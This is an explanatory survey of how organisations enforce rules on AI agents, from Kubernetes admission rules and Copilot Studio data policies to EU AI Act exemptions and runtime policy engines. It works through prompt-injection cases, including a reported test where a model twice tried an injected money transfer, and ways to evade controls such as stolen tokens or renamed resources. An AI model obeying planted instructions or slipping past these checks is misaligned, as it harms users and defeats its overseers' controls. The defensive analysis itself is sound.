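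An agent might be allowed to scale services up and down but never to zero, which would shut them off. Kubernetes authorization can allow or forbid scaling as a whole, but it cannot make an exception for one number. Podala Narasimha's admission rule can, because the number is part of the request's content. The rule rejects requests from agent accounts to scale to zero and allows other values. It also stops agents from deleting services or changing anything in the system's own namespaces. If the API server cannot evaluate the rule, it rejects the request, which is called failing closed.

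A gateway between the agent and its tools applies the same rule earlier. Podala Narasimha describes an attacker who writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. If the agent obeys, the gateway should refuse the call. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, or the agent has stolen a token and contacts the API server directly, the admission rule should still stop the request. The gateway has more information, such as which user the agent is working for, but the API server is harder to bypass.

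The published example rule covers only accounts in a namespace called "agents". In the full architecture, separate tool servers make the changes from their own accounts, so an operator who copied the example unaltered would leave those requests unchecked. The architecture's list of components does include tool accounts among those the rules should cover. The example rule would also let an agent cut a service from fifty copies to one, which could be nearly as harmful as cutting it to zero. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise. The paper supports the design by reasoning and reports no measurements of attacks stopped or delay added.

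*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a different check at the same point. A group of validators must first approve the agent's proposed change and sign their votes. When the request reaches the API server, an admission webhook works out which validators should have voted, checks their signatures and confirms that the votes meet the required threshold. Kubernetes stores the change only if all of this succeeds.

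Neither design covers the refund agent's main task. The agent sends refund requests to a payment service, and these don't change anything in Kubernetes, so they don't pass through the API server. A check on refunds has to sit between the agent and the payment service.

### Admission control for any action

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) extends the Kubernetes pattern to actions outside Kubernetes. Before acting, an agent proves its identity with a private key and presents a capability token, a signed statement of what it may do, to which resource and until when. The protocol then calculates a risk score and approves the action, denies it or refers it to a person. It issues a single-use execution token for each approved action and records every decision in a ledger.

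The payment service would have to refuse any refund without an execution token, or the agent could bypass the check. In Fernandez's sample code, a wrapper around each tool requests approval before the tool runs. A tool that a developer forgot to wrap would run unchecked.

The risk score is a sum with a ceiling of 100:

RS = min(100, B + F_res + F_ctx + F_hist + F_anom)

B depends on the type of action and is 35 for a payment. F_res depends on the resource and adds 15 if it is sensitive. F_ctx depends on the circumstances and adds 15, for example, if the request comes outside working hours. F_hist and F_anom add points for the agent's recent behaviour. At the standard setting, the protocol approves scores up to 39, refers scores from 40 to 69 to a person and denies anything higher. A payment from an ordinary account scores 35 and is approved, while the same payment outside working hours scores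 50 and is referred to a person.

Fernandez tested how an engine's memory of earlier requests affects its decisions. One simulated agent made 500 identical transfer requests, each with a basic score of 35. The engine approved all 500 with its memory switched off, but only two with it on. It added 15 points to the third request for repetition and sent it to a person, as it did with the next seven. The eleventh request got another 20 points for exceeding ten requests in a minute, which raised its score to 70, and the engine denied it. After three denials, the engine blocked the agent and refused the remaining 487 requests.

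The experiment shows that the counters work, but not that they distinguish misuse from ordinary work. All 500 requests had the same timestamp, so none dropped out of the time windows. An agent that repeated its request every three minutes would trigger neither of these two rules. A busy refund agent might trigger them all day, because it could easily pay three customers in five minutes.

Whether the engine catches repeated refunds depends on what the retailer defines as the resource. If all refunds draw on one account and that account is the resource, the third refund in five minutes goes to a person. If each order is a separate resource, refunds on 500 different orders count as 500 unrelated actions. Fernandez found in another test that slightly changing the resource name with each request avoided the repetition rule. The engine also counts each agent's requests separately. In tests with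 up to five agents working together, each got two requests approved before the engine intervened, so the retailer's forty agents could get eighty approved.

A decision took between 739 and 832 nanoseconds on a laptop, less than a millionth of a second. This covers only calculating the score, with the agent's history in the computer's own memory. Verifying one of the protocol's standard digital signatures took about 56 microseconds on the same laptop, roughly 70 times as long. The engine is also slower when several servers need to share the history. In a test with 500 agents, it handled about 376,000 requests per second with the history in memory, but only about 4,200 with it in Redis, a separate database, even after Fernandez grouped the database calls to save time. Redis ran on the same machine, so a real network would probably add more delay.

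Fernandez also ran one short session with a real model, DeepSeek-R1 8B. A weather report contained a planted instruction to send money to an attacker. The model tried twice, and the protocol denied both transfers. It then denied a legitimate transfer of 50 dollars to a savings account. The score depended on the type of action and the class of account, not the amount or the recipient, so every transfer in the session scored 80, which was high enough to be denied.

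The risk score therefore cannot enforce the refund agent's limit, since refunds of 50 and 350 euros receive the same score. The protocol's payment extension handles amounts separately, using a maximum that the retailer writes into the capability token when issuing it. The protocol checks every refund against that maximum. If the retailer issued the agent's token before 1 June, the maximum is 500 euros, and a refund of 350 euros on 2 June passes.

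Fernandez specifies that an agent's limits cannot change while it runs, and advises operators to write the policy version into each token so that nobody can silently change the rules after issuing it. This protects the retailer from someone quietly loosening a rule, but it can also delay a stricter rule, much as pinning a version does in Kubernetes. Every token must have an expiry date, so unless the retailer revokes the tokens, the delay depends on how long they last. The 500-euro limit would end by 2 June with one-day tokens, but could last until the end of August with three-month tokens.

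## What happens to agents already in use when the rules change?

An organisation that changes a rule can leave its existing agents under the old one, give their owners time to adapt, or apply the new rule to every agent at once. Microsoft at first left its customers' agents unchecked unless an administrator chose otherwise, then brought them all under its rules within about three months in 2025. The European Union's AI Act takes all three approaches, depending on the kind of system.

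### How Microsoft ended its exemptions

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents. It is part of the Power Platform, a group of products for building apps and automated workflows ("flows") with little or no programming. Microsoft calls people who build apps, flows or agents "makers". What they build reaches other services through connectors, such as one for email and another for a payment system. An administrator can write a data policy, or data loss prevention policy, that blocks certain connectors or forbids combining them.

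Originally, a data policy affected agents only after an administrator ran a separate command to turn on enforcement. SharePoint Europe's *Is Your DLP Working?* warned users of Power Virtual Agents (now Copilot Studio) that they might wrongly think their policies were working. The enforcement command could also exempt agents created before a chosen date. The exemption had no end date, so an old agent could stay exempt for as long as it ran.

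In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would change this. Its notice to administrators, which cloudscout.one's *MC973179* (2025) reproduces, describes three levels of enforcement:

- Disabled, then the default: Copilot Studio checks neither published agents nor updates to them.
- Soft-enabled: published agents keep running unchecked, but makers cannot update an agent that breaks a policy.
- Enabled: Copilot Studio checks both running agents and updates.

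Soft-enabled mode is a build-time check, so the new rule applies to an existing agent only when somebody edits the agent. The check also delays unrelated edits. Suppose the refund agent uses a connector that a policy blocks, and its maker notices that the agent gives customers the wrong address for returns. She cannot publish the correction until she removes the connector or persuades the administrator to change the policy. Until then, the agent keeps using the blocked connector and giving customers the wrong address.

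According to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot data loss prevention policy enforcement for Copilot Studio*, the company moved all customers to soft-enabled mode during January and February 2025 and planned to make full enforcement the default by March. Agents that administrators had exempted went through the same two stages, and the command for exempting them stopped working. An agent that had never been checked could therefore come under full enforcement within twelve weeks of the notice.

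Microsoft warned that the change could cause outages. Some administrators had written policies that blocked new connectors by default, which caused no visible problems for agents while the policies weren't enforced. Once enforcement began, such a policy could block Direct Line, a channel that links an agent to a website or app, or agents that people use without signing in. A retailer's public refund agent might well depend on both Direct Line and access without sign-in.

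Makers whose agents broke a policy saw a warning in Copilot Studio. If they tried to publish, they got a message that publishing had failed and that they should try again later, but it would keep failing until somebody changed the agent or the policy. The reason, such as a blocked connector, was in the detailed error data and a downloadable spreadsheet.

People using a published agent saw "Sorry, something unexpected happened. We're looking into it", followed by the error code DataLossPreventionViolation. Microsoft advises them to contact their administrator. An employee can do that, but a shop's customer has no administrator, so the retailer would have to watch for the error. Microsoft doesn't say how many agents stopped working, so it is hard to judge whether twelve weeks was long enough.

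### How a new rule reaches existing agents now

A Power Platform customer's account is divided into environments, for instance one per department. Microsoft's *Data policies* sets out seven steps by which a new or changed policy reaches what the customer has already built:

1. The platform saves the policy for the customer as a whole.
2. It passes the policy down to each environment.
3. The apps, flows and agents in each environment periodically check for a changed policy.
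4. When they detect a change, the platform evaluates each of them against it.
5. It suspends or quarantines any that break the policy, so that they cannot operate.
6. It scans the connections, which are saved credentials for using a connector. If the policy blocks a whole connector, the platform disables its connections.
7. Anything still running that tries to use a disabled connection, or a blocked action or tool server, fails at that moment.

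This process goes further than the Kubernetes warnings and Google Cloud's continuous validation, which report a violation but leave the software running. It can also stop more than the rule requires. If the retailer blocks the email connector on 1 June, step 5 suspends the whole refund agent, and customers can't get even a 50-euro refund.

The last two steps provide some protection if an agent is still running. Disabling a connection removes the credential for every agent. But if the retailer blocks only "send email" and still lets the agent read its inbox, the connection stays active, and the platform has to stop the forbidden call at step 7.

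Most policy changes take full effect within an hour, but the most extreme cases take 24 hours. Changes take longer when there are more environments, or more apps, flows and agents in them. Microsoft's *Impact of data policies on apps and flows* attributes the delay in suspending apps and flows to polling, in which the system checks for changes at intervals. Until the change takes effect, an agent that complied with the old policy can keep running as before.

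The documented controls cover connectors, their actions and the addresses they may reach, but not the amount in a refund request. The retailer could therefore use a data policy to remove the payment connector, but not to lower the refund limit from 500 to 200 euros. To lower the limit, it would have to change the agent's settings or add a check in front of the payment service.

Microsoft enforced DLP policies when makers edited flows before it enforced them while flows ran. It completed the rollout of runtime enforcement in June 2025, according to *Announcing major DLP enhancements for Power Automate and Copilot Studio*. The announcement covers ordinary flows and the "agent flows" that makers build in Copilot Studio.

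Microsoft also made policy changes easier to undo. If an administrator reverses a policy, the platform now reactivates cloud flows that comply again, provided it suspended them within the previous seven days. For example, a retailer that blocks the payment connector on Monday and finds on Tuesday that refunds have stopped can restart those flows by restoring the old policy. If the retailer doesn't notice for two weeks, it may have to reactivate them itself.

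In June 2026 Microsoft announced the general availability of Advanced Connector Policies, which also cover Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. These servers supply agents with tools through a common standard. Microsoft's notice to administrators, reproduced by itelio, describes a list of permitted connectors and actions. The platform blocks every certified connector that is not on the list, including new ones. It checks the list while a maker builds an agent and again at run time. Connectors that customers write themselves still need the older data policies.

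The notice lists 4 June 2026 as the release date, but according to a later update at the top, the feature "has been disabled" and Microsoft will set a new date. Customers may therefore have to keep relying on the older policies for now.

A list of permitted connectors can prevent one kind of grandfathering gap because it blocks new connectors by default, so no agent can come to depend on one before an administrator has reviewed it. On a platform already in use, however, turning on such a list could break every agent that needs a connector the administrator forgot to include. Microsoft recommends checking its inventory first. Since June 2026, a preview version has shown which connectors and operations each agent uses.

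### How many refunds escape the new rule

The length of the delay matters because agents keep acting during it. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 agents that break a new rule, and it checks agents only when somebody publishes them. Makers republish each agent at random times, once every 90 days on average. After *t* days, the share of agents that the rule has not reached is

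share = e^(−t/90)

This leaves about 717 agents after 30 days, 368 after 90 days and 17 after a year. The mean delay is 90 days, because under this assumption an agent that nobody has edited for a long time is no more likely to be edited tomorrow than one edited recently. If makers instead republished every agent on a fixed 90-day cycle, with the dates spread evenly, the mean delay would be 45 days and the rule would reach the last agent on day 90.

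The new rule never applies to agents that nobody republishes. If 100 of the 1,000 agents are never republished, about 431 remain under the old rule after 90 days and 116 after a year. Real agents probably differ in this way, since makers edit new agents often and may leave a reliable old one alone for years. An average taken from agents that are edited often would then make the gap look shorter than it is.

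A sweep every 24 hours reaches all 1,000 agents within a day, however rarely their makers edit them. If the organisation may change the rule at any time of day, the average delay is 12 hours. This assumes that the sweep corrects or stops any agents it finds breaking the rule.

To estimate how many refunds these delays would let through, suppose the retailer's refund agent pays 20 refunds of more than 200 euros each day, spread evenly over 24 hours. The new limit should stop all of them.

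| How the new limit reaches the agent | Mean delay | Refunds above the limit during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Republication at random, every 90 days on average | 90 days | 1,800 |
| Republication on a fixed 90-day cycle | 45 days | 900 |
| Sweep every 24 hours | 12 hours | 10 |
| Policy update that takes one hour | 1 hour | About 1 |
| Nobody ever republishes the agent | No end | 20 for each day it runs |

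If all 1,000 agents paid refunds at this rate, a publication check with random timing would still let through about 85 percent of the refunds that the new limit should stop in the first 30 days.

The retailer may owe most of these customers their refunds, so not all of this money is lost. Suppose a human reviewer would refuse one in fifty of the refunds. A 90-day delay would lead to 36 wrong refunds per agent, and a 12-hour delay to one for every five agents. A retailer could reasonably accept the shorter delay for refunds, but it might not for a rule against sending customers' medical records to outsiders, where a single violation can do serious harm.

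### What the EU AI Act exempts

Legislators face the same choice when they regulate systems already on the market. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include systems used for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of certain products. Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product law.

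The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because handling returns is not a listed purpose. But the classification can depend on what several steps achieve together. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines also address agentic systems that coordinate linked actions, where those actions serve a high-risk purpose. Suppose the same retailer also uses an agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

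Article 111 of the Act deals with systems that are already in use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives the amended text beside the old wording:

| What is already on the market or in use | What Article 111 requires |
|---|---|
| A high-risk system that predates the high-risk duties | Nothing until its design changes significantly |
| A high-risk system intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
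| An AI component of certain large EU databases and IT systems, in use before 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |
| A general-purpose model, released before 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| A system that generates text, images, audio or video, released before 2 August 2026 | Compliance with the duty to mark its output by 2 December 2026 |

Developers can use a general-purpose model, such as the language model inside an agent, for many tasks. The provider of an older model has a deadline to comply, while the provider of an older high-risk agent built on it may never have one. If the model's provider changes or withdraws the model to meet its deadline, the agent will need a different model, and the agent's exemption may then be in doubt.

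Article 111 does not exempt high-risk systems from the Act's prohibitions. From 2 December 2026, these include bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The 2026 amendments also changed who can obtain the exemption. The old wording exempted high-risk systems in use before 2 August 2026. The new wording refers instead to the date the high-risk duties begin, so postponing the duties also gave providers more time to qualify. The retailer's applicant-ranking agent will be exempt if the retailer starts using it in November 2027, but a new design first used in January 2028 will have to comply.

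The exemption can extend to copies sold later. An EU recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, explains that the exemption covers a whole "type and model" of system. If a supplier lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, it may keep selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. It could therefore sell its old applicant-ranking agent to a new customer in 2030. This gives suppliers a reason to put at least one unit on the market before December 2027.

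Some of the Act's duties for high-risk systems that are not exempt resemble continuous enforcement. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to evaluate whether it still complies. If a provider has reason to believe its system does not comply, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, even if nobody has edited it. The 2026 amendments dropped the plan for a compulsory monitoring template and instead require the Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

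These monitoring and correction duties do not cover exempt systems, because they are part of the Regulation. Under Article 111, the Regulation applies to the operators of older high-risk systems only after a significant change. The supplier of an exempt applicant-ranking agent therefore has no duty under the AI Act to look for faults that a competitor with a newer product must look for. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply to both.

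### When has an agent changed significantly?

Most agents soon change, so it matters which changes end the exemption. Article 111 refers to "significant changes in their designs" but does not define the phrase. Recital 177 of the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) analyses the definition of a substantial modification. CERRE is a research centre on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed.

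One of CERRE's examples is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings. CERRE considers these changes likely to be substantial if the initial assessment did not cover them. Several smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer applies the system to all its vacancies, without changing the software.
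- It periodically retrains the model on the most recent twelve months of applications, which may shift the results for some groups of applicants.
- It changes the scoring weights through the supplier's own settings page.
- The supplier replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the rankings changes considerably.

The last of these is the most common kind of change for agents. Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, so a model update that considerably changes who gets onto the shortlist could well affect compliance. But the update would not count as a substantial modification if the provider had planned and assessed it in advance. Giving the agent new tools may also be a substantial modification, even if the model stays the same. CERRE cites tools that let a system act more autonomously as an example of a change that can affect compliance.

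Another difficulty is that an exempt agent may never have had a conformity assessment. CERRE makes this point about general-purpose systems, which usually have no assessed starting point for comparison, and it seems to apply to older high-risk systems too. The supplier could use its own design documents from 2027 to argue that it had already planned for yearly model updates, but nobody would have assessed that plan against the Act's requirements.

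The risk an agent poses can change without any change to its own design. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarms after surgery. The first system's supplier releases an update, planned and declared in advance, that improves the estimates for elderly patients but changes what a given score means. The alarms may become less reliable as a result, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. An agent is in a similar position when the owner of one of its tools changes what the tool returns.

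The legal test can also apply to changes that an admission controller does not detect, such as when an outside company replaces the model an agent calls. Under the AI Act, the replacement could end a high-risk agent's exemption even if the retailer changed nothing itself. The retailer would first have to find out about the replacement.

Improving an agent may also end its exemption. CERRE lists changes to safeguards, such as filters and safety thresholds, among those that can affect a system's risk, and it reads the definition as covering changes that either raise or lower risk. Adding human approval to an old applicant-ranking agent probably wouldn't be enough by itself to end the exemption. But a cautious supplier might include as few improvements as possible in its updates, or none, to avoid a dispute over whether the agent must now comply. Soft-enabled mode gave makers a similar reason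 to leave agents unchanged.

In June 2026, when CERRE published its analysis, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not qualify as substantial, as existing guidance on medical software does. Until providers have such examples, they can most easily rely on the exemption for a system that runs a fixed model on its owner's machines. An agent built on a hosted model may lose the exemption within a few model versions.

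### Should existing agents be exempt?

People who comply with the current rules make plans based on those rules. A retailer that bought an applicant-ranking agent in 2026 may have trained its staff to use it and given up alternatives. If a new rule makes the agent unlawful, the retailer loses part of that investment and may be slower to invest again.

Stopping an agent can also harm people who had no part in the decision. If a platform suspends the refund agent overnight, customers wait for money that the retailer owes them. For a similar reason, the European Union gave providers of older generative systems four more months to mark their output, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market.

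Another argument is that changing a finished system often costs more than designing a new one correctly. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late, which threatened to raise compliance costs significantly. Some gaps in an old system may be impossible to repair. For example, if nobody recorded which data went into a model in 2024, the supplier may be unable to work that out in 2028.

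On the other side, an applicant whom an agent unfairly rejects in 2029 suffers the same harm whether the agent dates from 2027 or 2028. An exemption also favours established suppliers, because new ones have to pay for assessments that their older competitors avoid. It also gives suppliers a reason to keep old designs even when better ones exist.

Opponents of applying new rules to old agents sometimes call this retroactive. The word can mean punishing people for conduct that was permitted at the time or changing what they may do from now on, and the first is much harder to justify. The retailer's new limit is retroactive only in the second sense. It stops the agent from paying 350-euro refunds after 1 June, but it does not make the ones paid in April wrong.

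The case for exemption is stronger for some rules than for others. It is weak for the refund limit, because the retailer both sets the rule and owns the agent, and lowering a number takes a few minutes. The rule that a person must approve outside emails requires a new step in the workflow and staff to do the approving, so applying it immediately could leave hundreds of messages waiting. Compliance may cost much more for the applicant-ranking agent, but the possible harm to applicants is also much greater.

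Reliance, continuity and cost are mostly reasons to give owners more time. They do not justify an exemption with no end date, except perhaps where a system cannot be made compliant at all. In that case, somebody should openly choose between accepting the risk indefinitely and retiring the system. Under Article 111, the outcome depends instead on when the owner decides to change the design.

### Notice, end dates and trial phases

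An organisation can reduce disruption without permanently exempting its old agents, for example by announcing a rule before enforcing it. Microsoft's customers had up to twelve weeks between the notice and full enforcement. But if the retailer's agents issue 20 refunds a day above the new limit, two weeks of notice lets 280 more of them through. The retailer can reduce that number by applying the limit to new agents immediately and giving notice only for existing ones.

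Another way is to exempt existing agents until a fixed date. Article 111 does this for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems that public authorities use. Owners then know how long they have to adapt, and an old agent doesn't stay exempt indefinitely just because nobody edits it. The organisation needs a reliable record of when each agent went into use, or a maker could present a new agent as an old one. Under the AI Act's type-and-model approach, it would also need a record of each design.

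A trial phase, similar to the audit mode in Kubernetes, applies the rule without blocking anything. The retailer could log every refund that the 200-euro limit would have stopped, which would give it about 140 cases to examine after a week. If most were ordinary returns of winter coats, it might set a higher limit for coats before enforcing the rule. A trial lets through as many unchecked refunds as a notice period of the same length, but the retailer can discover a badly chosen rule before customers notice it.

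Soft-enabled mode worked partly as a trial because makers saw errors while their published agents kept running. But they saw them only when they published or managed an agent. If the maker had left the company, the first person to learn of the problem might be a user whose conversation failed after full enforcement began. Microsoft asked makers and administrators to check every agent in production for violations, which requires a complete list of the agents and of who is responsible for each one.

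## How does a runtime policy engine decide whether an agent may act?

A runtime policy engine holds each tool call before it takes effect, collects facts about it and compares them with the organisation's rules. It then allows, refuses or alters the call, or asks a person to decide. The engine can enforce a limit on a single refund using only the current call, but to enforce a limit on a day's refunds it also needs a reliable record of earlier calls. Changing the rule can disturb that record.

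### One refund request from start to finish

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a commercial policy engine, became generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and checks each request against the policies. Suppose the refund agent reaches its payment tool through such a gateway, and on 2 June the model proposes the 350-euro refund.

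The agent's software sends the call to the gateway, which holds it. The engine receives the caller's identity, the tool's name, the gateway the tool belongs to and the inputs, here the order number and the amount. It evaluates the retailer's rules, which are written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids something, and the engine allows a call only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does.

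If the retailer's only permit covers refunds of up to 200 euros, nothing permits this refund, so the gateway refuses the call and the payment tool never receives it. The engine records the outcome in its metrics and, if the retailer has turned on tracing, in a trace of the request.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* also uses a refund tool as its example. The stated requirement is that refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the rule's condition is `amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. The retailer would need `amount <= 200`, and a test with a refund of exactly 200 euros would catch the same mistake.

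### Why one component decides and another blocks

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in isolated environments called sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, every outbound connection goes through a proxy, which can block it. The proxy uses a separate engine, Open Policy Agent, to check whether the rules allow the connection. Security engineers call the proxy a policy enforcement point and the engine a policy decision point.

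The blocking component has to be on the route that the action takes, so a retailer may need one in front of the payment service and another in front of the mail server. Both can consult the same decision component, which lets the retailer keep its rules and its record of past actions in one place and replace the rules without rebuilding whatever carries the traffic. The drawback of this separation is that when no decision arrives, the blocking component must either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

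Both components have to be outside the model because a customer's email can influence what the model writes. If the model approved its own refunds, a message that caused it to attempt a refund could also cause it to approve that refund. NVIDIA places OpenShell's enforcement outside the whole agent process for this reason. The sandbox's only network route leads to the proxy, so even a program that ignores its proxy settings cannot connect directly to the internet.

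### Rules about a single call

In the rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose, each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The retailer's new limit could look like this:

```
rule @limit_refund
trigger refund
check amount_over_200
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A rule's trigger is an event, such as a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task. The rule applies only if every condition in its check is true. A developer writes each condition as a short function. For example, `amount_over_200` would read the amount from the proposed call.

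AgentSpec's four responses are to stop the task, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or tell the model which rule it is about to break so that the model can plan again. For example, the retailer could use a preset action to save an outside email as a draft for a person to review. Cedar returns only allow or deny.

AgentSpec intercepts the function that LangChain, a common framework for building agents, uses to run the agent's next step. It does this outside the model but inside the agent's own software. When the agent writes a Python program, AgentSpec checks the program's text before it runs, so a program that disguises what it does might pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that analysing how data moves through the code would make detection more accurate.

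Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the programs did not contain the fault the instructions asked for, so there was nothing to flag. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91 percent of the programs. The researchers, who also acted as the inspecting user, let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

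In simulated household tasks, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous action, including in a category where the agent had broken or dropped things in 79 percent of tasks. With AgentSpec, a self-driving system obeyed traffic law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck.

These results show that the language can express rules against known risks. They provide less evidence about unexpected ones, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 percent of risky code in cases o1 had not been shown, and prevented law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a moderate risk of bias, a grade they give to work with curated benchmarks, few domains and no independent replication.

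Progent, another engine, restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. According to *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), Progent uses an automated solver to check whether a policy update narrows or widens the set of permitted calls. Zhou and Zhang add that widening requires approval. The retailer could therefore lower its limit from 500 to 200 euros at once, but would need approval to raise it again. This prevents an update from expanding the agent's permissions unnoticed, though an update that narrows them too far can still block legitimate refunds.

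### Using a language model to collect the facts

Some rules depend on facts that are not in the tool call. Suppose a customer's email contains a planted instruction to send the refund to a different bank account. If the agent follows it, the call will contain a valid account number and an amount below the limit, but the account number will have come from the email instead of the retailer's records. The policy engine can easily check the amount against the limit, but it may not be able to tell where the model got the account number.

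Zhang and colleagues' system, ActGov, uses a language model for this task but does not let it decide whether the call may proceed. The system describes each call with facts of three kinds:

- facts that ordinary code computes, such as the tool's name or whether an approval is outstanding
- facts that a language model chooses from a fixed list, such as whether an argument came from the user or from outside content
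- combinations of these, built with "and", "or" and "not"

The engine then checks the facts against fixed rules. One layer limits the agent to the tools and resources its task requires. Another prohibits certain actions in every task, and a third sets conditions for uncertain cases, such as requiring a person's approval when the source of an account number is unclear.

Before deployment, a language model proposes rules, and a solver called Z3 searches for a gap in them. It looks for facts *r* and a verdict *v* such that

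Domain(r) and P(r, v) and not A(r, v)

Here Domain(r) means that the facts can occur together, P means that the policy gives this verdict on them, and A means that the verdict meets a safety requirement. A solution is a counterexample, such as the policy allowing a payment to an account number taken from an untrusted email. The developers repair the policy and repeat the search until Z3 proves that no solution exists. An administrator reviews the rules, and ActGov then freezes them.

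As with VeriGuard, the proof covers the rules but not the facts that a language model supplies. ActGov limits the damage from a wrong label by having the model choose from a short list of labels, so an attacker who causes a wrong label still cannot introduce a new permission.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov against planted instructions with four different models running the agent. On the benchmark AgentDyn, between 3.6 and 11.1 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence. ActGov reduced this to at most 0.7 percent, and Progent to between 1.1 and 2.9 percent. ActGov had an advantage because its developers had built its rules from the other half of the benchmark's attacks, with ten rounds of refinement and human review. Rules built on a different benchmark blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 10 percent of its ordinary tasks. A retailer that gave its agent new tools would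 probably have to rebuild the rules.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Suppose the retailer also decides that the agent may refund at most 1,000 euros a day in total. The two rules might look like this:

```
on refund(amount):
    deny if amount > 200

on refund(amount):
    deny if amount + total_refunded_today > 1000
```

A stateless engine keeps no record between calls, so it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same call. Suppose the agent requests a 200-euro refund for an order. The second rule allows the request if the agent has already refunded 300 euros that day, but forbids it if the agent has refunded 900. The call is identical in both cases, so a stateless engine must give the wrong answer in one of them.

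Lowering the limit on each refund does not solve this, because even at 10 euros each, 101 refunds exceed the total allowed per day. The only stateless rule that guarantees staying within that total is one that refuses all refunds.

The engine can enforce the rule if another component supplies `total_refunded_today` as an extra fact. AWS takes this approach in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AgentCore supports. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the interpreter computes such facts from the event history and adds them to the request before Cedar decides. Rules can refer to whether an event occurred within a period, how often it occurred, or the sum of the amounts.

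A rule that limits a running total must add up the right events. InfoQ reports an AWS example in which three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive at the same time under a 5,000-dollar cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the engine checks each one, so all three go through. Adding up requests instead makes the engine refuse the third, but this can be too strict, because a refund that the engine allows but the payment service rejects still uses up part of the day's budget.

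The history must also cover the right period and conversations. AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. Suppose the retailer opens a session for each customer, and 30 customers each get a refund of 150 euros in one day. The agent pays out 4,500 euros, but no session's total exceeds 150 euros. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a per-session limit is not a security control against a caller who can reset the count by starting a new session.

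The retailer's own software, outside the model's control, could assign one identifier to all of a day's refunds. The maximum window is 24 hours, which is enough for a daily budget but not a weekly one. Alternatively, the payment service could keep the total, which would then include refunds from other agents and from staff.

AWS made Dogwood a separate language because the tools that analyse Cedar rules mathematically do not work on rules that depend on past events. The retailer can therefore use those tools to check its 200-euro rule for errors before deployment, but not its 1,000-euro rule.

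### An engine that tracks what commands do

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) combines rules about an agent's past actions with machine-checked proofs. It is designed for agents that run shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer's operating system. The text of a command may not show what it does. For example, a command that runs a Python script could read a confidential file and send it anywhere.

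Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system. A proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether uses these records to infer a series of simpler actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real system and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

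Between commands, Tether remembers a sensitivity label for each file, a label for what the agent has read, and whether the agent has administrator rights. Suppose the refund agent can run shell commands and does the following:

1. It uploads `report.txt` to an outside website. The file is public, so Tether allows this.
2. It copies `fraud-notes.txt` over `report.txt`. Tether allows this too, but now labels the report as sensitive.
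3. It repeats the upload from step 1. Tether refuses.

Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, so a stateless engine would treat them alike. In simplified form, the labels change as follows, where σ(f) is the label of file *f*, T is the label of what the agent has read, and ⊔ means the stricter of two labels:

read f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)

copy f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f)

write g: σ(g) becomes σ(g) ⊔ T

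Copying the fraud notes changes the label of the copy but not T, so the agent can still upload public files. If the agent itself reads the notes, T becomes sensitive, and Tether's policy blocks it from uploading any file to outside sites. Schneider's two-state automaton for the email rule is less precise because it stores one bit for the whole task rather than a label for each file.

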